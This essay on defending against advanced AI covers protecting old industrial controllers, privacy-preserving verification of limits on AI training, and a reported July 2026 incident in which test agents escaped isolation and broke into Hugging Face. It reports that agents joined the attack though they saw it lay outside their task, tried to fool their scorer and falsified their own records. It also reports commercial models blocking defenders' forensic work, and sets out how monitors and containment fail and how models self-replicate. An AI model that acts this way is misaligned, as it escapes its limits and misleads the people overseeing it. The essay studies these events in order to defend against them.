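Power and water companies can update their office software like anyone else, but the controllers that open valves and switch circuits are harder to fix. These controllers may stay in service for decades, and a company that replaces them every 20 years renews only 5% of them a year. Some manufacturers have closed or no longer write updates, and operators can't restart a plant whenever a fix appears.

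AI can find flaws in a controller's software, write a replacement and test it on a simulated plant. An error in the replacement could itself cut off the water supply, so engineers then have to try it on real equipment, often during a planned shutdown, and in some industries a regulator must approve the change.

Companies can protect an old controller without changing it by putting a small computer in front of it that passes only a short list of permitted commands. This gateway is much easier to formally verify than a whole plant, because it is small and its job is easy to specify. For example, it could refuse any command to raise the chlorine dose above a safe level, whoever sends it. The proof would not help if an attacker reached the controller by another route, such as a forgotten modem or a technician's laptop, so the company first needs a complete list of the controller's connections.

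Some attacks will get through, but spare parts and equipment that people can operate by hand limit the damage. A water company can keep manual valves working and train staff to use them. An electricity company can store spare transformers, which manufacturers may take years to deliver, and practice restarting the grid without its usual computers. AI can plan the exercises, but people have to buy the spares and operate the valves.

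## Monitoring and verification that keep secrets private

Spare transformers and manual valves limit the harm from an attack, but defenders also need to know how large an attack to prepare for. Drexler's third step, continuing surveillance, is meant to establish the reliable upper limit on physical threats that he called for in his Future of Humanity Institute report.

Drexler adds that the limit should not be too cautious. If monitors can't tell a drone factory from a toy factory, they have to count both, and defenders must then build far more than they need or restrict toy makers. A tight limit takes detailed information, which invites mass surveillance because almost anybody could be untrustworthy and some dangerous work fits in a small building. To limit everyone's capacity to make pathogens, monitors would have to look into every laboratory and perhaps into garages. In *The Future of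 Surveillance*, a 2018 talk, Garfinkel describes the usual trade-off, in which too much surveillance can lead to creeping authoritarianism and too little to catastrophe. He thinks better methods could increase the benefits without increasing the drawbacks.

### Structured transparency

A system has structured transparency if it enforces agreed rules about who can learn what, when they can learn it and what they may do with it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) develop the idea in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* and credit Drexler with the name. The secret ballot is an old example, because everyone learns the result but nobody learns how a neighbor voted. A bomb-sniffing dog is another, because it can check a bag for explosives without revealing what else is inside.

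Most information is hard to share selectively. An owner who hands over a copy loses control of it. Facts also come bundled, so someone who shows a driver's license to prove their age also reveals their address. A trusted go-between could check the license and pass on only the age, but then somebody has to watch the go-between, who has seen the whole license.

Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five guarantees:

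- Input privacy: those who process the information can't read it.
- Output privacy: those who receive the result can't work backward from it to the private information.
- Input verification: recipients can check that the information comes from a source they trust.
- Output verification: recipients can check that the processing was correct.
- Flow governance: nobody can change the rules without the consent of the agreed parties.

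Suppose two states want to know how many AI chips they have between them. Cryptographic methods let them add their numbers without showing them to each other or to a third party, which provides input privacy. But if the result is the exact total, each state can subtract its own number and learn the other's. To provide output privacy, the calculation could report only whether the total is above or below ten million. Neither guarantee prevents a state from entering a false number, so the states also need input verification, which is the hardest part of checking an agreement on AI.

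Drexler's July 2024 essay *Security without Dystopia* describes tools for monitoring that keeps secrets private. Redaction removes identifying details. Query filters block some questions, and a "query budget" limits how many anyone can ask. Time windows close old records or delay access to sensitive ones. Sensitive actions can require approval from several parties with separate cryptographic keys. AI can search rich data inside a secure environment and report only the kinds of findings that people agreed on beforehand.

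Drexler imagines a system that combines these tools to detect plots such as hijackings or biological attacks. The AI may follow any clue but can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about that case, and strong evidence gives them access to more data, much as a subpoena does.

The limits protect people but also slow the investigators. In a country of 50 million, investigators who may ask about 500 people a month can examine only 0.012% of the population in a year, which prevents mass surveillance. But if the AI wrongly flags one person in a thousand, it will flag 50,000 innocent people, and checking them all would take more than eight years. The system would work only if the AI made far fewer mistakes or gathered more evidence before naming anyone to investigators. Drexler warns that complexity, reliability and trust become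 harder problems as these systems grow.

There is evidence that hostile states will reveal selected facts to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to surveillance flights with restricted cameras, to inspections of missile sites, and to leaving silos open to satellite observation. These measures helped each side count the other's missiles, but checking what is inside a warhead is harder.

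### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Inspectors who watch a state dismantle its nuclear weapons need to know that the objects are real warheads, but the state can't let them learn their design. An electronic instrument could measure a warhead and display only "genuine" or "fake". But the state might have rigged the instrument, or the inspectors might have altered it to store the measurements.

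Physicists have found a way to avoid recording the secret by adapting the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a claim is true without revealing anything else. The inspectors first choose a reference warhead, for example from a deployed missile, so that they have good reason to believe it is genuine. The host claims that a second object is identical to it.

The test sends neutrons through each object into detectors, where they leave bubbles that can be counted. Before the inspection, the host privately adds bubbles to each detector to make up for the neutrons that a genuine warhead will block. Suppose an unobstructed beam would leave 1,200 bubbles in one detector, and a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons for 700. The host adds 500 beforehand, so the detector ends with 1,200. Every other detector also ends with 1,200, apart from random variation, so the inspectors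 see a uniform result and learn nothing about the design. A fake that lets through enough neutrons for 900 bubbles would bring the total to 1,400 and stand out.

A dishonest host could prepare detectors that match a fake warhead, so the host has to supply one set of detectors for each object, and the inspectors randomly decide which set goes with which object. If one warhead is genuine and the other is fake, there is a 50% chance that each set goes with the object it was prepared for and the cheating is missed. After ten rounds with newly prepared detectors, the chance that the host escapes detection every time is less than one in a thousand.

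Experimenters tried this with a row of seven detectors, using aluminum and steel cubes in place of a warhead. The correct arrangement produced a flat result. Three altered arrangements were easy to detect, but a fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminum, was less clear because a genuine object would look that unusual about 1.3% of the time. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system* (2019) describes another proof of concept using neutron energies that are sensitive to particular isotopes and a physical filter that encrypts the measurement.

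The method protects the host's secrets only if the host is honest, because a fake produces an uneven picture that reveals something about the objects. It also works only if the inspectors have a genuine reference and keep the host from swapping it.

### How two rivals could check a limit on training

Computation is harder to inspect than warheads, because the same chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a forbidden model. Suppose two rival states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁵ operations to train one model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists published proposals with strict limits from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If a chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach the agreed limit in 23 days, 1,000 chips in under eight months, and 100 chips in more than six years. Each state therefore has to account for the other's clusters down to roughly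 a thousand chips.

The states begin by declaring and counting their chips. New chips are fairly easy to count, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a declared data center. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but could match only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites with 10,000 chips each.

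Each declared data center has to keep records that its owner can't falsify. Many chips already check which software they start, and designers could extend this feature so that the chips also record what they run. But a state may not trust chips that its rival designed or had a chance to alter.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway that avoids this problem. All traffic between the data center and the outside world passes through it. For each piece of data, it computes a hash, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. A passive optical splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the inspectors receive, so the owner can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes. The gateway also overwrites message details in which the owner could hide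 data, using random numbers that both sides help to generate.

Inspectors next choose some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them. The owner takes the data to a small computing center that both states guard, where machines repeat the work and report whether the results match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an owner who falsified 0.1% of the records, however many records there are. With only 100 checks, the chance is less than 10%.

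The comparison has to allow for small differences, because chips don't all round numbers in the same way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that lets a company's customers repeat blocks of training inside secure hardware and accept results within a set tolerance. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a model's answers with less computation, by examining only a fraction of the calculation.

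These checks can show that the declared work is real, but the owner may be doing other work as well. Inspectors can look for undeclared work by comparing the declared total with what the chips could have done. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. If the declared work accounts for 1.2 × 10²⁵ of them, about 10²⁴ remain unexplained, and an owner who used that gap every month could exceed the training limit in less than a year. Power sensors can narrow the gap by showing when the chips are busy and what kind of work they are doing.

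Finally, the states look for undeclared data centers. They can inspect suspicious sites, study satellite images and electricity records, interview staff, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence agencies. The table shows what each check reveals and misses.

| Check | What the other state learns | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many chips there are, who owns them and where | Chips sold before the counting began |
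| Records from chips or a gateway | Hashes of the work, but not its content | Forbidden work whose results stay in the building |
| Recomputing samples | Whether the sampled records are true | A few false records outside the sample |
| Power sensors | When chips are busy and on what kind of work | Work that closely resembles the permitted kind |
| Inspections | Whatever inspectors can see at a site | Sites that nobody thinks to visit |
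| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Whatever spies and staff find out | Projects with few and loyal staff |

The inspected state also learns which records and places its rival finds suspicious. It could use this to guess what the rival's spies know, so inspectors should choose some of the records and places they check at random.

### The odds of finding a hidden site

A weak detection method can work well if inspectors repeat it. If each inspection has a 20% chance of finding a hidden data center, ten independent inspections have about an 89% chance of finding it (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

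The result depends heavily on the inspections being independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the site lacks the feature inspectors look for, so that no number of visits would reveal it, and that otherwise each inspection has a 29% chance of finding it. Each inspection still has a 20% chance on average, but ten of them now find the site only 68% of the time. Combining different methods, such as electricity records and interviews, helps more than repeating one.

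Inspectors also have to find the site before it finishes its work. A site with 10,000 chips reaches the limit in 23 days, so with monthly inspections they have about a 20% chance of finding it in time. A site with 1,000 chips needs more than seven months, which allows seven inspections and a 79% chance of discovery, if inspectors can recognize a site that small.

Satellites probably can't find small data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images and found every data center in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Large sites need distinctive cooling towers, but a site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if its owner tries to hide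 it, though the largest would be hard to conceal. These figures rest mainly on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Workers are a better source of information when a project is large. If a hidden site has 200 workers and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87%. With 20 workers, it is 18%. AI that takes over the work of running data centers would therefore weaken one of the best ways of finding hidden ones.

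More searching also produces more false accusations. If each inspection has a 2% chance of a false alarm, ten inspections have an 18% chance of at least one. Rivals therefore need a way to settle an accusation, such as a follow-up visit, before either abandons the agreement.

### What people had built by December 2026

The methods that depend on people are the closest to ready. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper without formal peer review, drew on 18 expert interviews to assess six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They consider whistleblower programs ready to implement and note that interviews and intelligence work have precedents. They are unsure how well any of the three would work against a state determined to cheat, since that depends on how many people know about the cheating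 and how well they keep it secret.

Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about the technical layers, which are chip features, network devices and sensors. They expect that cheaters could get around these layers until research makes substantial progress. The chip layer still needs thoroughly checked security features and manufacturers willing to adopt them. The other layers need new devices, tamper-proof enclosures, tests for faked data, and small computing centers that both sides trust. If all this work succeeds, they think each layer could provide separate evidence of compliance, so a failure in one would not ruin the rest.

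Some of that research had advanced by the end of 2026. Cankaya and colleagues presented their gateway as a design, and estimated that a demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small engineering team, plus fairly cheap parts. Their design covers only part of the problem, because guards must still stop people from carrying data out of the building, and the computing center that repeats the work must also be secure.

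In two 2026 studies of power sensing, researchers trained programs on labeled examples of AI training and other work, and the programs then recognized training with 97% and 98% accuracy. But detection fell as low as 43% when the researchers disguised the training in ways the programs had not encountered.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took an approach closer to the warhead test. He recorded the electric current of one Nvidia H200 chip while it did permitted work, and had a program flag any current that looked different. The program had seen no examples of training, yet it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained it, even when the training was disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, the program caught all 188 episodes hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

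The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to combine signals from many chips before acting. One alarm is too few for a reliable rate, and the test used one chip and a small model, with no operator adapting to the detector. If the owner corrupts the reference recording, the monitor can also miss hidden training without any sign that it has failed. Inspectors can test the monitor by running known training, but Kimpson found that this exposes only some of these failures.

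All of these trials are much smaller than a real data center. Scher and Thiergart's survey *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some of the remaining research must happen in sequence, so it has to start early. Extra money or AI assistance would not fully make up for a late start, so verification research is a good use of the preparation period even if no agreement is in sight.

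### An AI inspector that both sides can trust

Two rival states can erase an AI system after it inspects their code, but they can't make a human inspector forget what they read. *defense favoured coordination design sketches*, a LessWrong post, suggests that secure AI systems could act as intermediaries for information too sensitive to share. An AI inspector, which would be a bounded service in Drexler's sense, could read an entire training run inside a sealed building and report only "compliant", "violation" or "unclear".

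Such an inspector could leak very little. Each answer is one of three options, so it conveys at most 1.6 bits. Weekly inspections would therefore reveal at most about 82 bits a year, while a model with a trillion parameters contains trillions of bits. This limit holds only if no information escapes in other ways, such as through the timing of the answers.

An inspector restricted to limited answers can still give false ones. The state that supplied it could have trained it to overlook certain violations or make false accusations. Both states could examine its code, but nobody can yet read a large model's parameters well enough to rule out hidden behavior like this. Sharing control of the building doesn't solve the problem, because the flaw would already be inside the model.

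Each state could supply an inspector, and the states could investigate whenever the two inspectors disagree. The inspectors would be unlikely to collude, since the states have opposing interests, but either state could have its inspector raise false alarms. To measure how often each inspector is right, the states could mix in invented cases, some with violations and some without. These would have to look exactly like real cases, because an inspector with a well-designed hidden rule might misreport only the real ones.

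Simple equipment avoids part of the problem. Cankaya and colleagues rely on passive optical splitters because it is very difficult to show that a complex chip contains no hidden circuits. Drexler also argues that being open about how a monitoring system works can help rivals trust it. AI inspectors are therefore most useful for deciding where to look, but an accusation should be settled by recomputation or a physical check, which both sides can understand.

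### Fewer chips every year

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit on computation gradually stops covering dangerous models. Suppose the requirement fell by two thirds a year. A model that needed 10,000 chips for 23 days would need about 1,100 chips for the same time two years later. Those chips would fit in a building that satellites can't distinguish from a supermarket. An undeclared stock of old chips would also become more dangerous each year, even if nobody added to it.

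Lowering the limit would mean monitoring many more data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Developers may also learn to spread training across many small sites or consumer hardware.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Tracking new chips and monitoring known data centers depend less on where the limit is set, because inspectors watch each chip individually. The two also observe that existing proposals focus more on known data centers than on finding hidden ones. A limit on training computation therefore gains time but won't hold permanently. Limits on missiles, aircraft and drone factories should last longer, because better software doesn't shrink these nearly as fast as it shrinks the computation needed for training. This supports Drexler's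 emphasis on physical capability.

### Who controls the monitors

People who run a monitoring system could turn it against rivals or citizens. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that their tools do not guarantee that they will be used for good purposes. A hostile company could train an algorithm on people's encrypted online activity without reading it, then use the results to manipulate them. The tools enforce the rules they are given, and the people who set those rules may have different interests from the people being monitored.

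Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power. They recommend restricting it to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Buterin similarly proposes chips that stop running without three international signatures.

If any three of five keyholders can open more data, a government that captures three of them controls the system. Requiring all five makes capture much harder, but lets one keyholder block an urgent investigation. The system can require three keys to examine one suspicious data center and all five to change what it collects.

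Keys and filters work only while their operators respect them or can't get around them. In Drexler's system for detecting plots, the AI reads rich sources of data, so someone who seized the computers could remove the filters and read everything. By contrast, someone who seized a data-center gateway's records would get hashes, and someone who seized the warhead detectors would learn nothing about a genuine warhead. Designers can most reliably reduce the harm from a takeover by not collecting sensitive information.

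This kind of verification is practical for large, distinctive things such as data centers and missiles. It is much less practical for biology, where a dangerous project can resemble ordinary research and inspectors would need detailed access to many laboratories. Defenders against biological threats have more reason to rely on DNA screening, clean air and early detection, which reduce the danger without limiting what everyone can do.

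## Finding and stopping a rogue agent

Clean air and DNA screening work even if nobody knows who the attacker is, but Drexler's fourth step deals with threats that need a response, if possible a mild one. Responding to a rogue agent means detecting it, tracing its source, cutting off its computers and credentials, repairing the damage and making sure no copies survive. Two companies had to do most of this in July 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

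### The attack of July 2026

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. OpenAI reported that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, got around their isolation, and found one another on an unapproved message board.

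Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Some recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway.

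The investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so the account of its response comes from OpenAI.

### Noticing the agent

OpenAI had several chances to notice before the attack. The table follows its own chronology.

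| Date (2026) | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| June 27 | Suspicious scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to the hacking test and let the test run |
| July 5 | Signs that agents had administrator control of an internal server | Staff rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7 |
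| July 19 | Unusual use of accounts tied to the same server | Staff stopped the tests, and the next day linked them to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on. On-call staff let a hacking test continue two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face began on July 11. Signs of hacking probably seemed normal during such a test. On July 5 and 6, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand that agents were cooperating.

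Hugging Face noticed the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the break-in. However, several tools raised alerts during the attack that nobody prioritized enough or connected in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which covers Hugging Face's later technical report. The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face machine early on Saturday, July 11, and took their last recorded action on Monday afternoon, about 58 hours later.

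OpenAI has since expanded its use of AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to go from running their first command at Hugging Face to gaining administrator control of several groups of machines. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that assessment knowing what to look for.

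The rule will also produce false alarms. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If a monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand of 30,000 agents, staff would spend 15 hours checking the 30 alarms. People who check many false alarms start to dismiss them.

The July agents were easier to monitor than a more capable agent might be. OpenAI found that they wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated scorer, and it saw little evidence that they tried to deceive people. But they did try to falsify their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though OpenAI says none that it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Monitors that depend on reading an agent's reasoning would fail if the agent concealed it.

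Defenders can add alarms that don't rely on an agent's honesty. In an article for the training company SANS, Rob T. Lee recommends planting fake credentials and fake systems. No legitimate user has a reason to touch these, so any use of them is a strong warning. Lee says agents can't easily tell them from real ones, but he is describing the agents of 2026.

### Finding out whose agent it is

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it knew that an AI system was responsible but not which model or whose. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

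The connection emerged on July 20. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, they learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. OpenAI went public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

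Identifying the source therefore took until a week after the attack ended, even though both companies were cooperating openly. They learned more by comparing evidence than by studying it separately. AI companies and the firms they might harm could make such comparisons routine by exchanging hashes of suspicious server names and account details.

A developer that wanted to stay hidden would not join such an exchange, so the police would have to investigate. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under American computer-crime law, and notes that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A government might be much less willing to believe this of a rival, so it needs good evidence of where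 an agent came from before it retaliates.

No agency had a clear duty to establish the cause. OpenAI invited the outside investigators and set the dates they could study. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. *Locked Down*, Leicht's essay on American AI policy, mentions a frequent comparison with the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence about an accident but has no direct power to regulate. A similar body could investigate without an invitation.

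### Cutting off computers and credentials

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion by cutting the agents' network access and canceling the credentials they had taken. The attack was already weakening by then because many agents' runs had ended early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many stopped at once, so part of the decline may not have resulted from anyone's decision to stop the agents.

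The victim of an attack can remove an agent only from its own systems. OpenAI's tests continued after July 13, and on July 19 agents took control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure. That day, agents running a different model found a cryptographic key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Canceling credentials isn't much use unless it is complete, which is hard. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded the rest.

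In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By July 23 OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. On July 25 it stopped training and using the model and others derived from it. On July 29 it found one more version, lightly used, and shut it down. OpenAI took nine days to find every version in use within the company, even though it had built them.

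Stopping a running agent does not remove what its model has learned. OpenAI trained the research model while earlier agents' messages were available to it. Staff later reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious cases of unapproved communication between agents became much more frequent as training went on. A new agent built on the same model could behave the same way, which is a good reason to stop work on models derived from it too.

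Only OpenAI could switch off the models, and in June whoever was on call had to decide whether to do so. OpenAI now plans to specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Lee's post-mortem recommends deciding in advance which named person has the authority to shut agents down. That person has to be able to act on weak evidence, because the June alert looked at the time like part of an ordinary test.

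Governments had little formal power over such a decision. Leicht describes American oversight in mid-2026 as a set of requests that AI companies chose not to refuse. An executive order told the National Security Agency to define which models concern national security. When officials felt excluded from the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, they imposed export controls that took it off the market. So the government could withdraw a model in practice, but it used a foreign trade tool, which is a poor way to stop an agent that is already attacking someone.

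### Repairing the damage, with help from AI

Hugging Face closed the routes the agents had used and replaced credentials. According to Lee, it also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because the agents had scattered test code that looked just like hidden malicious software. He expects this to be common in attacks by AI agents because they unintentionally generate a lot of misleading evidence. Rebuilding everything suspicious takes more work than removing a known intruder, but defenders can do it without knowing exactly what happened.

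AI was most useful for working out what had happened. Hugging Face had language models read a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline and list the affected credentials. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. These were bounded jobs of the kind Drexler has in mind, in which the AI produced reports and did not need control of the network. But the log analysis helped mostly with understanding the incident and cleaning up, so it does not show whether responders ever need an agent.

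The defenders first tried leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator studying attack code from an attacker writing it. The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials private. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. Providers could also approve security teams in advance for access with fewer restrictions, although a team would still have to send sensitive evidence to an outside company.

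### Other incidents in 2026

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, the earliest of which took place about three months before, in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software published by Anthropic's Mythos 5 model ran on 15 systems. Leicht also refers to cyberattacks that Anthropic's models launched from inside the UK AI Security Institute's testing environments. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI described incidents involving the institute as separate from its own.

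In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites over the summer. On September 20, after OpenAI had begun to strengthen its controls, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The quicker response is encouraging, but another escape suggests that isolation alone is unreliable. After the July attack, researchers told Axios that better security controls won't by themselves prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

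The developers of all these agents kept records, investigated and told the public. Leicht argues that the visible incidents come from careful organizations for now because few others have such capable models, and expects less careful developers and criminals to get them later. The record also leaves out incidents that nobody discovered or admitted, so no one can tell from it how often an agent escapes unnoticed.

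### Preventing copies

As far as OpenAI's report shows, the models stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout the attack. The agents ran programs on other people's machines, including programs that restarted themselves on eleven machines at Hugging Face, but these were small tools without the model's intelligence. The attack ended when the agents' runs ended. An agent that had copied its model elsewhere would have been much harder to stop.

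*RepliBench* (2025), by the UK AI Security Institute, tests some of the skills a model would need to replicate itself: obtaining resources, copying a model's parameters out of a protected system, installing the copy on a new computer and keeping it running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of 20 counting only the hardest versions. The models could rent cloud computers and copy parameters past simple security, but they struggled to pass identity checks or set up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

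*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a paper from Fudan University in China, reported a more alarming result. Two open-weight models created working copies of themselves, one in five of ten attempts and the other in nine. However, the models' files were already on a computer that the models controlled, so they did not have to get past a developer's security. Both sets of tests used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and nobody hunted for the copies in either. The tests show that copying a model is not difficult in itself, but provide little evidence about whether a newer model could steal its parameters from a well-guarded company.

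Developers can slow the theft of a model enough to notice it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it takes about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from the computers that hold the model to 10 megabits per second, copying takes more than nine days. An agent might compress the model or find another route, so the limit gives the monitors more time but does not replace them.

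A stolen copy also needs somewhere to run. A terabyte fills the memory of eight Nvidia H200 chips, so the copy could not hide on an ordinary home computer. Companies that rent out such chips could check who their customers are and close suspicious accounts. They already have that authority, but each can act only on its own machines, and one careless company would be enough to give the copy a place to run. None of this helps with open-weight models, which nobody can recall, so defenders could remove only the individual agents that run on them.

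### When the agent has already spread

An agent with copies in many places would leave governments with drastic options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research organization RAND, examines three that one government could in principle attempt alone and at short notice.

The first is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a wide area. The pulse could also cut power to hospitals and water systems, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosion for an attack on them. Equipment outside the affected area, or shielded from the pulse, would keep running.

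A global internet shutdown would be meant to keep the agent from moving. It might involve interfering with the protocols that connect separate networks, but the internet has so many cables and alternative routes that this could be practically impossible, according to 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI*. A shutdown would also disconnect the people trying to coordinate a defense, and would not stop copies already running.

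The last option is to release a specialized AI to hunt the rogue one. This would cause the least destruction if it worked, but the rogue agent might turn the hunter to its own advantage. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that Vermeer found all three options unreliable, highly uncertain and prohibitively hard to carry out, with catastrophic side effects. Vermeer told Vox that people still propose such options as though they were workable.

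Different people would control each option. Only a nuclear state's leaders could order the pulse, while a shutdown would need the cooperation of network operators in many countries. A private company might control a hunter AI. Governments can practice these decisions in advance, and RAND has begun running exercises for this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the most senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

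Stopping an agent becomes much more disruptive with delay. On June 27, OpenAI could have ended one test and lost some results. Two weeks later, Hugging Face had to rebuild a third of its infrastructure, and against an agent that had spread, a government might have to consider damaging its own power grid. The mild measures Drexler hopes for are therefore available mainly at the beginning, when the evidence is weakest. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the three investigators called the July attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. A far more capable agent might give no such warning, so Drexler wants the defenses and the limits on physical resources in place before it exists.

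## Deciding who must take part

Drexler wants defenses that work even against a developer who never agreed to any limits. But each developer outside an agreement is another possible source of a rogue agent, and defenses sometimes fail. How much of the world must cooperate therefore depends on how good the defenses are.

### Trading participation against defense

Suppose ten AI developers refuse to join an agreement, and each has a 5% chance a year of releasing a dangerous agent. Suppose also that defenses stop 90% of such agents. Each developer then has a 0.5% chance a year of causing a failure. Ten developers over ten years make 100 such chances, so the chance of at least one failure is

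1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.1)^100 ≈ 39%

If five of the ten join, the ten-year chance of at least one failure falls to 22%. If all ten stay out but defenses stop 99% of agents, it falls to 5%. The table gives the chance for other combinations.

| Developers outside | Defenses stop 90% | Defenses stop 99% | Defenses stop 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 39% | 5% |
| 10 | 39% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 22% | 2.5% | 0.25% |
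| 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |

One outsider facing a 90% effective defense is about as dangerous as ten facing a 99% effective defense or a hundred facing a 99.9% effective defense. These figures are invented, and three things could change this comparison.

The developers who join may be the ones who least need to. Suppose five of ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of releasing a dangerous agent, and the other five each have a 9% chance. If only the cautious five join, the ten-year risk falls from 39% to 36%, but if only the reckless five join, it falls to 5%.

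Members can also lose control of their agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which signed the main American safety accord two months later. If twenty members each had a 0.5% chance a year of releasing a dangerous agent, and defenses stopped 90% of such agents, the chance of at least one member's agent getting through within ten years would be nearly 10%.

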